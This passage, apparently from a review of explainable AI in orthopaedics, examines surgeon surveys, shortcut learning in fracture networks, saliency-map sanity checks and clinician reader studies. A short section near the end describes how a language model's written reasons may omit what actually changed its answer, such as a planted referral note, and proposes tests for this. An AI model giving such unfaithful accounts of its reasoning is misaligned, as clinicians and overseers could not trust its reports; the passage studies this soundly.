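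A surgeon can check a reported fracture against the X-ray, but has no such easy way to check a treatment suggestion based on dozens of variables. If surgeons dislike advice they can't check, that could explain why respondents viewed the two uses differently. But treatment decisions also carry higher stakes, and surgeons may regard them as more central to their profession than reading images. The survey didn't include a version of the treatment tool that gave its reasons, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. Respondents rated declining skills in the next generation of surgeons as the most substantial drawback (64.5%), and a tool that explained its reasoning well could raise the same concern.

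### The misreported 47.9%

Kumar, Gowda and colleagues (2025), in *Advancements in Machine Learning for Precision Diagnostics and Surgical Interventions*, write that 47.9% of orthopaedic surgeons in the ISAKOS survey distrust AI because of limited real-world validation, which seems to connect distrust with the slow uptake of AI. In their next sentence, they call the "black box" nature of deep learning a critical barrier, so a reader could easily take the figure as support for that claim too.

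The survey's fourteenth question was "Do you know the difference among AI, ML and DL?", with ML and DL standing for machine learning and deep learning. Of the 211 respondents, 101 (47.9%) answered yes and 110 answered no. None of the 26 questions asked whether respondents trusted AI, and the survey did not find that opacity keeps surgeons from using it.

The abstract may have caused the mistake. It says that 52.1% "reported uncertainty or lack of differentiation" among the three terms, then gives 47.9% in brackets without explanation at the end of the sentence. The table in the full paper is clear. The closest actual result is that 64 respondents, about 30%, gave a lack of evidence of efficacy as a reason not to use AI. This supports the reliabilists' complaint about missing proof more than the complaint about opacity.

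### Making clinicians choose

Clinicians welcome explanations from AI, but the results cited here don't show that they would leave an accurate tool unused because it lacked them. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* cites a survey by Diprose and colleagues in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI. The physicians weren't asked what they would give up for it, and a surgeon has little reason to refuse an explanation that requires no sacrifice. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that clinicians found explanations useful in 20 of the 22 assessments that measured this.

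*Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* reports interviews with clinicians about software that interprets electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Most did not particularly want to understand how an algorithm reached its decision, as long as it was highly accurate. Some pointed out that existing software gives no reasons, and that experienced doctors read these recordings partly by instinct. One, describing how overwhelmed clinicians are, said "I actually want to know less". A few disagreed, saying that explanations would increase their trust and reveal an algorithm's weaknesses.

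The majority's answer depended on a guarantee of high accuracy, which no fracture tool or risk model can offer. Clinicians may want explanations more when they know a tool is sometimes wrong, and also once they have used one. Targeting AI's *Nothing works without the doctor* summarises a study by Samhammer and colleagues of physicians who had tested a tool for predicting risks in kidney transplant patients. The physicians were positive about the tool overall but asked for better explainability and more control.

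A discrete choice experiment measures such preferences more precisely. Researchers show each participant a series of hypothetical products that differ in several features, and ask which they would choose. Suppose surgeons had to choose between two fracture tools. Tool A finds 92% of fractures and shows only a box and a score. Tool B finds 88% and also names the sign it detected. After many such choices, the researchers estimate how much each feature adds to a tool's appeal, which economists call utility. The usual model gives the probability of choosing tool A as

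$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(U_A-U_B)}}$$

where $U_A$ and $U_B$ are the utilities of the two tools. If each extra percentage point of sensitivity added 0.2 and an explanation added 0.6, surgeons would regard an explanation as worth three points of sensitivity. Tool A's four extra points would add 0.8, leaving it 0.2 ahead, and the model would predict that 55% of surgeons choose it. The same method can put a price on an explanation in money or in seconds per film.

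Nobody seems to have published this experiment with orthopaedic surgeons. The closest study is *Physicians’ preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools* (von Wedel and Hagist, 2022), in which German radiologists could choose between hypothetical AI tools or choose none. The tools differed in provider, application, effect on quality, time saved and price. Explanation was not one of the features, so the results can't show how much radiologists value it. In a systematic review of such experiments on healthcare AI, Zhang (2026) calls for researchers to match the features they test more closely to the decisions people face.

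The way preferences are measured can change the results. *Physician preferences for prescribing Chinese patent medicines during pregnancy*, a study unrelated to AI, measured the same physicians' preferences in two ways. When the physicians rated seven considerations directly, all seven received about equal weight, with fetal safety at 15.6% of the total. When they chose between hypothetical medicines, fetal safety accounted for 71.1% and their own experience with the medicine for only 1.0%. Surgeons who rate explainability as "important" in a questionnaire might likewise give it great weight or almost none when they have to choose.

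Studies differ on whether patients and the public value explainability more than accuracy. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a survey by Haggenmüller and colleagues in which dermatology patients compared AI systems with different features. Explainability accounted for 26.6% of their preference and diagnostic accuracy for 20.6%. But when members of British citizens' juries had to choose between a more accurate system and a more explainable one for healthcare, 86% to 92% chose accuracy. The survey's percentages depend on the options the researchers included. If every system on offer is fairly accurate, accuracy will make little difference to people's choices, however much they care about it.

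Surgeons may not share the juries' view. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* notes that patients are used to relying on someone else's judgement, while an unexplained recommendation changes the physician's role as decision-maker. Physicians may also expect to answer for the decision and explain it to the patient.

### What clinicians already use

Opacity has not stopped physicians from taking up AI tools that summarise medical research and standards of care. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* covers 1,692 physicians in all specialties. The share who used AI for at least one task in their practice rose from 38% in 2023 to 72% in early 2026. Summarising research and standards of care was the most common use, rising from 13% in 2024 to 39% in 2026. The tools that write these summaries generally run on large language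 models, which are among the most opaque models.

Use for diagnosis grew more slowly, from 12% to 17%. This fits a milder version of the opacity argument, in which clinicians accept an opaque tool when they can check its output. A physician can look up the research behind a summary or correct a draft letter, but may have no quick way to verify a diagnosis. The slower growth could also be because mistakes in a diagnosis are more dangerous, because regulators demand more of diagnostic software, or because physicians most want to get rid of paperwork. When the AMA asked physicians what would help them adopt AI, the factors they most often rated important were proof of safety and efficacy (88%) and assurances about data privacy (86%).

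Fracture software would be a better test for orthopaedics, because many products show only a box around the suspected fracture and a score. If surgeons and emergency doctors refused to work with opaque tools, these products should have failed. NICE has allowed four of them in urgent care, but neither its guidance nor any of these surveys reports how many hospitals have installed fracture software or how often their clinicians look at its output.

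The surveys provide only rough evidence. In early 2023, 25 of the 211 ISAKOS respondents (12%) said they always or often used AI to make diagnoses from images, and 135 (64%) said they never did. The survey had no questions about which products they used or whether these gave explanations. Even an accurate count of installations would be weak evidence of surgeons' own preferences, since hospitals usually buy the software and emergency staff are often the first to use it. To compare the uptake of opaque and explained tools fairly, researchers would also need pairs of products with similar accuracy, price and ease of installation.

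### What the surveys can show about cause

Surgeons who are interested in AI are more likely to answer a questionnaire about it, so these surveys probably overstate enthusiasm. In the Massachusetts General survey, 27 of the 31 surgeons and trainees who replied (87%) said they were likely or very likely to use AI risk models today. The true share among all 90 people surveyed could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the 59 who did not reply would use them, to 96%, if all of them would. The researchers acknowledge that those who replied were probably more open to such models. In the AGA survey, more than nine in ten of the surgeons invited did not take part.

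This bias also affects the reasons surgeons give. If those most opposed to opaque models did not reply, the surveys understate opacity as a barrier. But the surgeons who did not reply may have been busy or uninterested, and opacity would matter very little to them. Nobody has followed them up to find out.

The Massachusetts General survey can't show how much distrust would reduce the use of risk models, because the researchers told respondents to assume that they trusted the source of the data before asking whether they would use the models today. Four of the five questions assumed trust in this way. The other asked how likely respondents were to trust AI risk models, and 23 of the 31 (74%) said likely or very likely.

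In the same survey, only 17 of the 31 respondents (55%) said they were likely to change a patient's management when a model they trusted disagreed with their own judgement. This reluctance fits the opacity argument, since disagreement is when a surgeon most needs to know the model's reasons. But a surgeon might be just as reluctant to defer to a colleague who gave full reasons, and the survey has no data for that comparison.

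Respondents also tend to agree with the statements in a questionnaire. Familiari and colleagues asked respondents whether they agreed with definitions of AI, machine learning and deep learning. Between 81.5% and 90.5% agreed with each definition, although more than half had just said they could not tell the three apart. This tendency may have inflated the colorectal survey's figures, because its respondents were asked whether they agreed with barriers the researchers had listed.

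The Romanian model has a related weakness, because its data come from one questionnaire that each doctor completed once. A doctor who is enthusiastic about AI will probably rate it as useful, easy to use, advantageous and trustworthy, and will also intend to use it. The coefficients would then partly reflect general enthusiasm, and raising trust on its own might not change anyone's behaviour. The questionnaire also measured only whether doctors intended to use AI once it was "available and appropriate for clinical practice", which is easy to agree to.

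To find out whether opacity causes surgeons to avoid AI, researchers would have to vary only the explanation. They could install the same risk model in 20 orthopaedic departments, randomly choose ten to receive an explanation with each prediction, and record how often surgeons opened the model over the following year. If use fell at the same rate in both groups, opacity would be an unlikely cause. If it fell only in the departments without explanations, that would support the opacity argument with evidence it now lacks, but it would not show that the explanations were faithful or improved surgeons' decisions.

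## Whether explanations show that a model uses sound clinical signs

Surgeons want explanations so that they can compare a model's reasons with what they know about bones and injuries. This comparison protects patients only if the explanation reveals when a model relies on a shortcut. Researchers have found shortcuts in orthopaedic networks. In the best-documented case, they found them by changing which X-rays they tested the network on, not by looking at a heatmap.

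### A network that used the scanner to predict fractures

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) collected 23,602 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and used 17,587 of them to train models that predicted 20 things from the image alone: whether there was a fracture, five facts about the patient and 14 about how the hospital had handled the case. All 20 predictions were better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for predicting the model of scanner and 0.79 for predicting whether the X-ray order was marked as a priority. For fractures it was 0.78, which looks like the score of a model that really does detect fractures, but not very well.

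A network can reach such a score without detecting any fractures. Suppose an emergency department's scanner takes 1,000 hip X-rays, of which 100 show a fracture, and an outpatient clinic's scanner takes 1,000, of which five do. A network that only tells the scanners apart, giving every emergency X-ray one score and every clinic X-ray a lower one, has an AUC of 0.74. Researchers can expose this by pairing each X-ray that shows a fracture with a fracture-free X-ray from the same scanner. The scanner then no longer predicts whether there is a fracture, and the network's AUC falls to 0.50.

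Badgeley and colleagues applied this method, called matched testing, to many variables at once. They kept the 207 fracture films in their test set and repeatedly selected a similar number of fracture-free films, matching the two groups more closely each time.

| Fracture-free films in the test | AUC for fracture |
|---|---:|
| All of them | 0.78 |
| A random selection | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
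| Matched on age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent fall | 0.67 |
| Also matched on scanner, department and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last result is no better than chance. Its 95% confidence interval was 0.46 to 0.58, so the network may have detected a few fractures directly, but most of its apparent performance came from the patient and hospital variables. Matching on age and sex alone made almost no difference, so a developer who stopped there would have missed the problem. Many public datasets don't record the scanner or department, so researchers who use them can't run the full test.

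This network was poorly equipped to detect fractures. Its training set had only 572 fracture films, and the researchers suspect that this small number led it to rely on the shortcut. They also shrank every film to 299 by 299 pixels. If a film shows 40 centimetres of the pelvis, each pixel covers more than a millimetre, and a fine fracture line may disappear.

They also ran matched tests on a hip-fracture network that William Gale and colleagues built in Adelaide, Australia. Its AUC was 0.99 on both randomly selected and matched films. Gale's team had cropped each film to the hip joint, which removes background that may identify the scanner, and kept the image at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. This test was less demanding because the Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on. Gale was also a co-author of the New York paper. The result still shows that matching does not greatly lower the score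 of a network that detects fractures directly.

Badgeley and colleagues argue that software working on its own may benefit from patient and hospital information, whether or not anyone knows it uses them. This holds only while the hospital keeps the same scanners and routines. They see more danger in a clinician combining the output with the patient's history, because the clinician may count the same fact twice. A simulation that combined the network's score with patient data as if the two were independent had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The average loss was small, but a clinician seeing one patient would not know how much of the score was new information.

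### Knee X-rays that predict beer drinking

Peter Schilling, an orthopaedic surgeon, and his colleagues Brandon Hill and Frances Koback trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, which no knee could show. The networks did this with surprising accuracy, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research project.

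The researchers attribute these results to confounding variables such as X-ray equipment and marks that identify the clinic. Eating habits differ from place to place, so identifying the clinic can help a network predict its patients' diets. Attempts to remove these clues had little success because the networks used others, and one network could predict the year an X-ray was taken. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, raise the same concern about networks that predict patients' outcomes from X-rays.

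Training a network to predict from knee images whether a patient eats refried beans is a useful control because beans leave no mark on a knee. Accuracy above chance must therefore come from something else in the images, and a network that predicts arthritis may have access to the same clues. The control doesn't prove that an arthritis network uses them, but it shows that accuracy alone cannot establish that a network has found a medical sign. Software can draw a heatmap for a meaningless prediction as easily as for a sound one, and Dartmouth Health illustrates its article with heatmaps from the refried-bean predictions.

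### An audit of the Adelaide network

The Adelaide network passed matched testing, but this did not rule out other faults. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, compared it with five radiologists on 400 hip X-rays, half of which showed fractures. The network's AUC was 0.994 and the radiologists' was 0.969. The network missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm.

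The researchers then did an algorithmic audit, which is meant to find the worst mistakes a system could make instead of measuring its average performance. They listed ways the system could fail, compared results across groups of patients and types of fracture, and had a radiologist examine every error. The planned comparisons showed nothing alarming, but hips with abnormal bone appeared unusually often among the errors. The researchers rechecked the films and found six with a severely deformed femoral head or Paget's disease, which disrupts the structure of bone. The network was wrong on three of these six, compared with 2.5% of all 400 films. With only six films, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 88%, so this finding only identifies a group that needs more testing.

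When the audited network was tested on 81 films from Stanford, in California, its AUC was still 0.980, but its sensitivity at the threshold chosen in Adelaide fell from 95.5% to 75.0%. To bring sensitivity back above 95%, the researchers had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001, which reduced specificity from 100% to 87.8%. A heatmap could not have revealed this problem, because it shows which areas influenced a score, not whether the threshold suits the hospital.

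Heatmaps were somewhat useful in the audit because they suggested a hypothesis to specialists who had time to investigate it. Grad-CAM often highlighted the inner edge of the femoral neck, which forms part of Shenton's line, a smooth curve that surgeons check for breaks. It rarely highlighted the outer edge, even where a fracture had clearly broken it. The network had also missed one badly displaced fracture in which the displaced bone happened to leave a plausible unbroken curve along Shenton's line. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that the network may classify a hip as intact when it shows such a curve, but they say that one error is not enough to establish this. Researchers could test the idea by collecting more displaced fractures, with and without an intact-looking curve, and comparing the error rates.

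### Heatmaps that look right when the answer is wrong

Many orthopaedic papers use heatmaps as evidence that the network is sound. In *Prediction of osteoporosis from simple hip radiography using deep learning algorithm* (2021), Jang, Choi and colleagues trained a network to detect osteoporosis, or fragile bone, on hip X-rays of women aged 55 or over. It was right on 82 of 101 test films. Two orthopaedic surgeons reviewed the Grad-CAM heatmaps and judged all 101 appropriate, including the 19 for wrong answers, because the highlights followed the outer layer and inner lattice of the upper thighbone. Jang and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was valid.

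But if every map looks right, the maps cannot help a surgeon find the wrong answers. The odds that an answer is correct, after the surgeon sees an appropriate map, are

$$\frac{82}{19}\times\frac{P(\text{map looks right}\mid\text{answer correct})}{P(\text{map looks right}\mid\text{answer wrong})}=\frac{82}{19}\times\frac{1}{1}$$

The chance of a correct answer was 81% both before and after the surgeon saw the map. If the surgeons had approved 90% of the maps for correct answers and 30% of the maps for wrong answers, an approved map would have raised the chance to 93%.

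Approval was easy because a doctor had cropped the films around the hip, leaving little background to highlight, and because osteoporosis can affect any part of the bone. The paper reports a kappa of 1.000 for the surgeons' agreement. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, but it is undefined when both raters give every item the same rating, because chance alone would then produce complete agreement.

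The maps also failed to show that the network performed worse on new data. On 117 external films, the AUC fell from 0.867 to 0.700, and the network misclassified 19 of the 31 women without osteoporosis as having it. Jang and colleagues again found that all the maps matched the bone. They had criticised an earlier osteoporosis network with high reported accuracy because its heatmaps highlighted the wrong area. By that standard, a reader might prefer a less accurate network because its maps looked better.

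The heatmaps may still have correctly shown which areas the network used. A network can use the right area and misjudge it, just as a radiologist who misses a fracture has usually looked at the right bone. A heatmap that highlights the bone is therefore weak reassurance, although one that highlights a hospital label would be a good reason to investigate.

### Comparing heatmaps with clinicians' outlines

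Surgeons may be generous when asked whether a map is appropriate. A stricter test is to have clinicians outline the fracture without seeing the map, then measure how much the two overlap. *Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps Supporting AI-based Advice* (Pe, Famiglini and colleagues, 2024) used this test on 27 X-rays of spinal fractures. Four radiologists, two still in training, outlined each fracture, and software combined their outlines.

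The main measure was intersection over union, which divides the area shared by the map and the outline by the total area they cover together. Maps made directly from the fracture network, using a close relative of Grad-CAM, scored 7.3% on average. They covered only about 27% of the outlined fracture on average, and the score was lower still because highlighting outside the outline also reduces it.

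The radiologists hardly agreed with one another either (kappa 0.025, where 0 means no better than chance). They worked from cropped, sometimes blurred images and could not adjust the brightness. Low overlap with their outlines is therefore not strong evidence against the maps. Pe and colleagues conclude that a map need not match human opinion to be useful as a second view. Even if so, a surgeon still needs other evidence that the second view is right.

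The best overlap score, 8.3%, came from networks that Pe and colleagues had trained to imitate the original heatmaps. The imitations matched the clinicians' outlines slightly better than the originals did, even though they were one step further removed from the network that made the diagnosis. Ranking explanations by overlap can therefore favour plausible explanations over ones that are faithful to how that network works.

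Pe and colleagues also tested faithfulness more directly by replacing the most and least highlighted pixels with a blend of their neighbours and measuring how the network's confidence changed. Grad-CAM scored 0.141 on this test and a random map 0.005, so the heatmaps contained information about the network. Simpler measures, which multiplied the image by the map, barely distinguished Grad-CAM from the random map.

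Overlap can also vary greatly between networks that do the same job. *Explainable Two-Stage Xception-Swin Transformer Learning* (Shah, Wajid and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Lysdahlgaard of 20 networks for wrist and elbow X-rays. The study measured overlap with the Dice score, which is 0 for no overlap and 1 for a perfect match. Across the networks, scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.73 for wrist fractures and from 0.18 to 0.84 for elbow fractures. The highest overlap was on elbows, although the networks were much less accurate there, at 60% on average compared with 81% on wrists.

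In *Secure Diagnostics* (2025), Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues had orthopaedic surgeons mark the important areas on 69 fracture X-rays, then compared an ordinary network with networks trained to resist tiny, deliberate changes to an image. In the most resistant network, the brightest 15% of the saliency map contained 63% of the surgeons' points, compared with 26% in the ordinary network and about 15% expected from a random map. Najafi and colleagues conclude that resistant networks rely more on clinically relevant features. But ordinary networks tend to produce noisy maps, so the ordinary network may have used the fracture even if its map didn't show it.

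### Whether a heatmap depends on the trained network

A convincing heatmap may reflect the X-ray itself more than what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a test for this, in which they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the heatmap each time. This gradually destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that reflects that learning should change.

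Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, which traces only positive influences from the output back to the pixels, stayed almost the same throughout. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. On a wrist X-ray, an edge detector would trace the bone's surface, which is also where a surgeon looks for a break, so such a map could seem to show expert judgment even if the network had learned nothing.

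A second test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Grad-CAM maps changed again, while Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the object.

Later papers reported different results for some methods. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) repeated both tests on medical images. Randomizing the model's weights greatly changed the Grad-CAM maps but not the maps from several other methods, including plain gradients, which had passed in 2018. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task. On tasks designed to avoid this problem, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed.

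Grad-CAM passed these tests, but a map that moved from one wrong area to another when the weights changed would also pass. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) therefore adds further checks, including whether separately trained copies of a network produce similar maps. Two copies can still learn the same shortcut, so similar maps don't prove that the network uses sound clinical signs.

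### When two methods highlight the same area

Shah and colleagues, however, conclude that their network for detecting abnormalities in seven parts of the arm and shoulder learned genuine signs of fracture instead of shortcuts. They compared heatmaps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients, with heatmaps from occlusion, which masks one patch of the image at a time and measures how much the network's confidence drops. If both methods highlight the same area, they argue, that area affects the network's answer. The average correlation with the occlusion maps was 0.76 for Grad-CAM and 0.74 for a variant, Grad-CAM++.

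Agreement between a gradient map and an occlusion test is better evidence than a single map that looks right. Occlusion covers parts of the image and measures how the model's output changes, so it can show when a gradient map highlights areas that have no effect on the output.

Agreement between the two methods doesn't rule out shortcuts. If a network relied on a hospital label, covering the label would lower its confidence, and a good gradient map would highlight the label too. The methods would agree because both correctly showed the network's reliance on the label. Shah and colleagues inspected examples and saw that the highlights were mostly on bone, but a shortcut can be there too. A plaster cast or a metal plate covers the bone, and a scanner's characteristic contrast affects the whole film, so masking one small patch would leave most of that contrast in place.

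*Mask of Truth*, which tested networks on medical images with different parts covered, supports this objection. The results gave strong evidence of shortcuts on chest X-rays. They gave no such evidence for detecting glaucoma in photographs of the back of the eye, and the study warns that a network may focus on the correct region without using the correct feature.

The correlation of 0.76 may also overstate the agreement. Shah and colleagues calculated it over whole maps, so two maps could correlate well because both were dark in the corners and bright near the joint, even if they disagreed about the fracture. The methods are not fully independent either. Najafi and colleagues point out that the effect of masking a patch is approximately

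$$S(i,j)\approx-\nabla f(x)_c\cdot\Delta x_{i,j}$$

where $S(i,j)$ is the fall in the score for class $c$ when a patch at position $(i,j)$ is covered, $\nabla f(x)_c$ is the gradient of that score and $\Delta x_{i,j}$ is the change in the pixels. The approximation works best for small changes, and Grad-CAM takes its gradients at a late layer instead of at the pixels, so the two methods can still disagree. But some agreement is expected from the mathematics alone.

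Shah and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion of limitations, where they call the maps illustrative evidence rather than definitive proof because their dataset had no outlines of the fractures and no experts assessed the maps. That is a fairer reading of their results than the claim that the network had avoided shortcuts.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Researchers can measure how well explanations expose shortcuts by training a network on images that contain a known one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with hand and knee X-rays. They added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that a network could use the tag to estimate bone age. For other networks, the shortcut was a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a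 network relied on its shortcut, the researchers added the shortcut to other X-rays and checked that the network assigned more than 85% of them to the associated class.

The four saliency methods tested, which did not include Grad-CAM, could reveal that a network relied on the tag if the user already suspected it and examined a film that contained the tag. They worked less well for the blur, which has no distinct shape. When the user did not know what to look for and had only films without the shortcut, none of the methods reliably separated the faulty networks from the sound ones. Some saliency maps also suggested that a network relied on the tag when it did not, so a map that appears to show a shortcut still needs checking.

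The same researchers asked 200 people to judge whether a network was fit for use, this time with pictures of dogs. None of the explanations helped participants detect shortcuts unless they were warned that there might be some. Even then, only concept-based explanations helped, and only when the shortcut was visible. About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model, but they were not clinicians reading X-rays. A surgeon would recognise an odd highlight on a hip more easily than most people would on a dog, but would have no such advantage with a subtle blur.

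*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) found that explanations contain a significant amount of information about whether a network relies on a shortcut, even when nobody knows the shortcut in advance. People may be unable to see that information. This finding supports using software to compare thousands of explanations during development, but it offers little help to a surgeon looking at one heatmap in a clinic.

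A more direct check is to edit the suspected sign in the image and observe how the output changes. *RoentMod*, which artificially modifies chest X-rays, is one such method. In orthopaedics, researchers could remove a fracture line from a wrist X-ray while leaving the cast and label unchanged. If the fracture score stayed at 0.87, the line was very unlikely to be the reason for it. But the edit must look realistic, or the network may respond to traces of the editing instead.

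### Testing written reasons

The reasons a language model gives for an answer may not have influenced that answer. A model that reports a wrist fracture "because the outer surface of the radius is interrupted" may instead have relied on a cast in the image or a referral note that mentions a fall.

Researchers can test a model's stated reasons as they test heatmaps, by changing one thing and comparing the answers. Suppose they give a model 100 wrist films without fractures, then show it the same films with a note saying that a colleague suspects a fracture. If 20 answers change to "fracture" and only five of those explanations mention the note, the other 15 leave out what changed the answer. To test a sign that the model names, researchers could edit it out of the film. If the diagnosis and the stated reason stayed the same, the reason would be a false description of both the edited film and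 how the model reached its answer.

A written reason can help a patient even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. If it points to a real fracture that the surgeon had overlooked, the fracture justifies treatment. This makes written reasons more useful than heatmaps for checking a single diagnosis, as long as the sign is visible. They are much less useful for discovering shortcuts, because a model that relies on which scanner was used can still describe a fracture correctly.

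## Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

A heatmap may help a surgeon find a fracture even if it fails to expose a shortcut, and a perfectly faithful heatmap may not help, so researchers have to study the decisions clinicians make with explanations. The most informative experiments compare clinicians working alone, with the AI's answer, and with the answer plus an explanation. If accuracy were 80% alone, 86% with the answer, and 87% with both, the explanation would have added one percentage point. Many experiments don't test the AI's answer without an explanation. In this example, they would find only the total gain of seven points, and a reader could easily attribute all of it to the explanation.

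### Heatmaps for spinal fractures

The main orthopaedic experiments come from Milan, where Federico Cabitza of the University of Milano-Bicocca works with surgeons on fractures of the thoracic and lumbar spine. These fractures are hard to see on ordinary X-rays, so clinicians have much room to improve at detecting them.

In a 2022 pilot, seven doctors read 12 X-rays, four of which the AI had misread. The doctors made 12 errors in 84 readings and corrected six of those errors after seeing a heatmap. One published account calls the improvement in accuracy significant, but another gives a p-value of .21 for the corrections, which is not statistically significant. With so few errors, one or two doctors could have determined the result.

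A later, larger study, *Color Shadows 2* (Natali, Famiglini and colleagues, 2023), reports that heatmaps had a "clear and positive impact" on how well radiologists detected these fractures. However, a 2026 systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, lists the same study as finding no improvement in accuracy when maps accompanied the AI's predictions. Both descriptions could be accurate if the doctors did better with the AI and its map than alone, but no better than with the AI's answer only. The positive conclusion in *Color Shadows 2* concerns heatmaps in general, because the analysis did not separate the kinds of map. A footnote says that another paper would do so.

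That other paper may be Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence-based XAI*, which shares five authors with the 2023 study. Eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists each read 18 X-rays, all shown with the AI's answer and a Grad-CAM heatmap. For half the X-rays, the heatmap came from the network's last convolutional layer, as is usual, and for the other half it came from the layer before, which gives a finer map. Half the doctors saw heatmaps in the usual blue-to-red colours, with the AI's answer in words. The other half saw single-colour heatmaps in which the colour showed the answer, red for a fracture and blue for none.

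Doctors were 4.1 percentage points more accurate with the finer maps than with the coarser ones. The difference was 13.4 points when the AI reported a fracture. When it reported none, accuracy was 5.9 points lower with the finer maps, although that difference could be due to chance. In one film, which showed a rare fracture that splits a vertebra from front to back, the finer map highlighted a telltale bend at the front of the bone. The coarser map mainly highlighted the bony projection at the back, which this type of fracture does not involve.

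The group shown the usual colours did 4.9 points better than the group shown colour-coded ones, although a physician had suggested the colour-coding because it showed the AI's answer at a glance. Only one of the groups also received the answer in words, so colour may not explain the difference.

Famiglini and colleagues expanded the 16 doctors' scores into samples of 100 by drawing from them repeatedly, which makes the results look more precise than 16 doctors can support. Their 95% confidence interval for the advantage of finer maps, 4.5 to 5.9 points, excludes the 4.1 points they observed. The finer and coarser maps also appeared on different films. Every doctor saw a map every time, so the experiment can help a developer choose between maps but cannot show whether any map is better than none.

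### Similar cases instead of an answer

In *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) tested an AI that showed doctors similar past cases instead of giving an answer. Sixteen orthopaedists, ten of them spine specialists and six in training, each diagnosed 18 X-rays. After each diagnosis, the software showed three past X-rays with known outcomes: the two most similar that matched the doctor's diagnosis and the most similar with the opposite diagnosis. The doctor then gave a final diagnosis, which produced 288 pairs of initial and final diagnoses.

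| First diagnosis | Final diagnosis | Decisions |
|---|---|---:|
| Right | Right | 222 |
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50 |
| Total | | 288 |

The doctors were right 227 times at first (78.8%) and 233 times at the end (80.9%). If the similar cases had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about half the time (p = .53). That test treats the first and final diagnoses as if they came from different doctors. A fairer test uses only the 16 answers that changed, 11 from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 21% of the time. Neither result is close to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

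The 2026 review nevertheless calls this gain significant. The mistake may come from another measure, "technology impact", which compares the odds of a correct decision with and without support. Cabitza and colleagues describe their result on this measure as slightly positive and significant. But applying the standard formula to the table above gives an odds ratio of 1.14 (95% confidence interval about 0.76 to 1.71). The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so these counts don't establish a benefit on that measure either.

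The effect may still be real. Six fewer errors in 288 decisions is one fewer in every 48, and a hospital that reads thousands of spinal X-rays a year might value that. The researchers estimate that reliably detecting an effect of this size would take about 6,000 decisions, or more than 300 doctors reading 18 films each. They would also need a group that looked at each film again without seeing similar cases, because a second look alone may correct some errors.

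Doctors' opinions of the tool poorly predicted its effect on their accuracy. Trainees rated the similar cases as more useful than specialists did, but no trainee became more accurate, while six of the ten specialists did. The trainees had less room to improve because their initial accuracy was higher (83%, compared with 76% for the specialists).

### The case for each diagnosis

In a later experiment, the Milan group showed doctors arguments for both possible answers. Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *From Oracular to Judicial*, had 16 spine surgeons and radiologists diagnose 18 difficult X-rays alone, then again with two heatmaps, one marking the evidence for a fracture and the other the evidence against it. The software did not recommend either diagnosis. (The 2026 review gives the number of participants as ten, but the paper's figure is 16.)

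On complex cases, experienced doctors became more accurate (p = .045) and confidence also rose. Less experienced doctors benefited less, perhaps because comparing two maps takes more effort. The abstract also reports an overall accuracy increase of 0.24 without a unit. If that means 24 percentage points, it would be far larger than any other effect of an explanation described here, so it needs confirmation.

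The p-value of .045 is just under the significance threshold, and it applies to only one group of doctors on one group of films. Dividing a small study by experience and difficulty creates several chances to find a significant result. The finding justifies repeating the experiment with more doctors, but it is weak evidence for changing how hospitals present AI.

### Neurosurgeons grading brain tumours

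In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Jin and colleagues, 2024), 35 neurosurgeons graded gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on 25 MRI scans. They graded each scan first without AI, then with the AI's prediction, and then with both the prediction and a heatmap. Many experiments lack the middle condition, in which clinicians see the prediction without an explanation. The heatmaps came from SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages the resulting maps.

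| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Neurosurgeon alone | 82.5% |
| With the AI's prediction | 87.7% |
| With the prediction and a heatmap | 88.5% |

The prediction added 5.2 points, a significant improvement. The heatmap added another 0.8 points, or about seven decisions out of 875, which was not significant. Some clinicians changed their decisions after seeing the heatmap, but 31% of those changes were wrong.

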